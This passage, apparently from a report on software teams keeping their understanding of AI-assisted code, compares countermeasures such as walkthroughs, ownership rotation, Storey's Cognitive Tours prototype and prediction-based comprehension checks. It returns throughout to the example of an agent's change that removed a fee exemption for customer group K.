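| Keep changes small enough to review in one sitting | More pull requests and more waiting | The author splits 5,000 lines into 25 parts that nobody considers together |
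| Have someone other than the author walk the team through the code | Six hours of working time for a one-hour meeting of six people | The presenter reads out an AI-written summary |
| Rotate ownership of parts of the program | Slower work while the new owner learns | The name on the list changes, but everybody still asks the old owner |
| Design the core by hand and let AI fill in the rest | Some of the time that AI would have saved | A developer approves the model's design with little thought |
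| Diagnose some faults without AI | Slower repairs | The team practises on faults whose causes it already knows |

Keeping changes small wouldn't have protected group K, because the agent's whole change to the fee code was two lines long. Rotating ownership has a better chance, since a new owner may ask what K means while somebody can still answer. A walkthrough can raise the same question, especially if the account manager attends. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time for the remaining developers of an important system to regain the knowledge lost when its only expert leaves.

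To design the core by hand, a person writes the names, inputs and outputs of the main functions, and AI writes the code inside them. For the late fee, they would make the customer's group an input to `late_fee`. If an agent later removed the exemption, the function would still receive the group but no longer use it, which a reviewer or an automatic check could detect.

A team can practise diagnosis by planting a fault in a copy of the program, or by having people who weren't involved in an old incident find its cause. Practising during a real outage would make customers wait.

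### Storey's Cognitive Tours

A walkthrough leaves no record for people who join the team later. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for creating walkthroughs that last. A developer marks waypoints, such as a user's need, a decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question, and links them on a map. A tour leads through some of the waypoints in order, with comments on why they matter and how they connect. A tour of the late fee might start with the promise to group K and continue to the decision record, the function and the scenario that checks it. It could end with the open question of whether the promise also covers interest.

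Storey and colleagues developed a similar idea twenty years ago, but few people adopted it because the tours were hard to keep up to date. In the new version, AI compares the map with recent changes to the code, reports descriptions that no longer match and suggests waypoints to add. People normally write the explanations themselves, because Storey expects them to understand more by deciding what matters and putting it into words.

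The published experience comes from Storey, who used the tool for six months while developing it. In one evening of work with AI, Storey made more than 20 commits and recorded none of the decisions on the map. The next day, the AI check found that one of these decisions contradicted an existing decision record. Storey took some days to write a new record and found the work tedious, but the record helped when development resumed weeks later.

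This suggests that the checks can find outdated records, but not that tours improve a team's understanding. Storey calls the tool a design proposal and plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both together. Its measures will include how well people can predict a program's behaviour and how much effort the tours take. Developers can ask the AI to draft a tour's text, so a team in a hurry could end up with tours that nobody has thought about.

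### Measuring what a team understands

One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommends a check every three months. The team picks files that change often, finds out which of them AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. If one engineer leaves, the other still has the knowledge, but both may have learned the same mistake. If AI-written documentation wrongly describes group K as premium customers, two engineers who have read it will give the same wrong answer, even in separate interviews. Someone who knows the contract has to check their answers.

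A company can also directly test whether people understand what a change will do by comparing their predictions with the results. Before a change goes live, the programmer writes down which invoices it will affect. The company then runs the old and new code on last month's invoices. If the programmer expects 900 invoices to rise by 5 euros each, and the comparison also shows 120 invoices for group K rising by 30 euros, the team discovers the deletion before any customer pays. Qiao and colleagues suggest a smaller version, in which an AI assistant asks the programmer to predict a test result before running the test.

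But a programmer can accurately predict the effect of a change that is wrong. One who thinks the exemption is unnecessary will correctly predict that group K pays once it is removed. The account manager should therefore see the list of affected customers too. Last month's invoices may also lack unusual cases, and a team that makes only simple changes will get misleadingly high scores.

Repair time, the warning sign Starr and Storey suggested, is easier to collect, but it depends on how hard the incidents are and leaves out faults nobody has noticed. For a fairer comparison, a team could regularly plant faults of similar difficulty in a copy of the program and time the repairs. At 30 minutes per fault, as in Sankaranarayanan's experiment, a round in which six people each repair one fault would take three person-hours.

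Another source suggests measuring the share of rules whose reason nobody knows. This would put group K on a list of questions for the account manager. But if managers made a low share a target, people could meet it by inventing reasons.

Managers can spoil any of these measures by using them to judge individuals. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend using comprehension scores only for whole teams, and Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to have no effect on performance reviews. Programmers who fear being judged have a good reason not to ask about a rule they don't understand.
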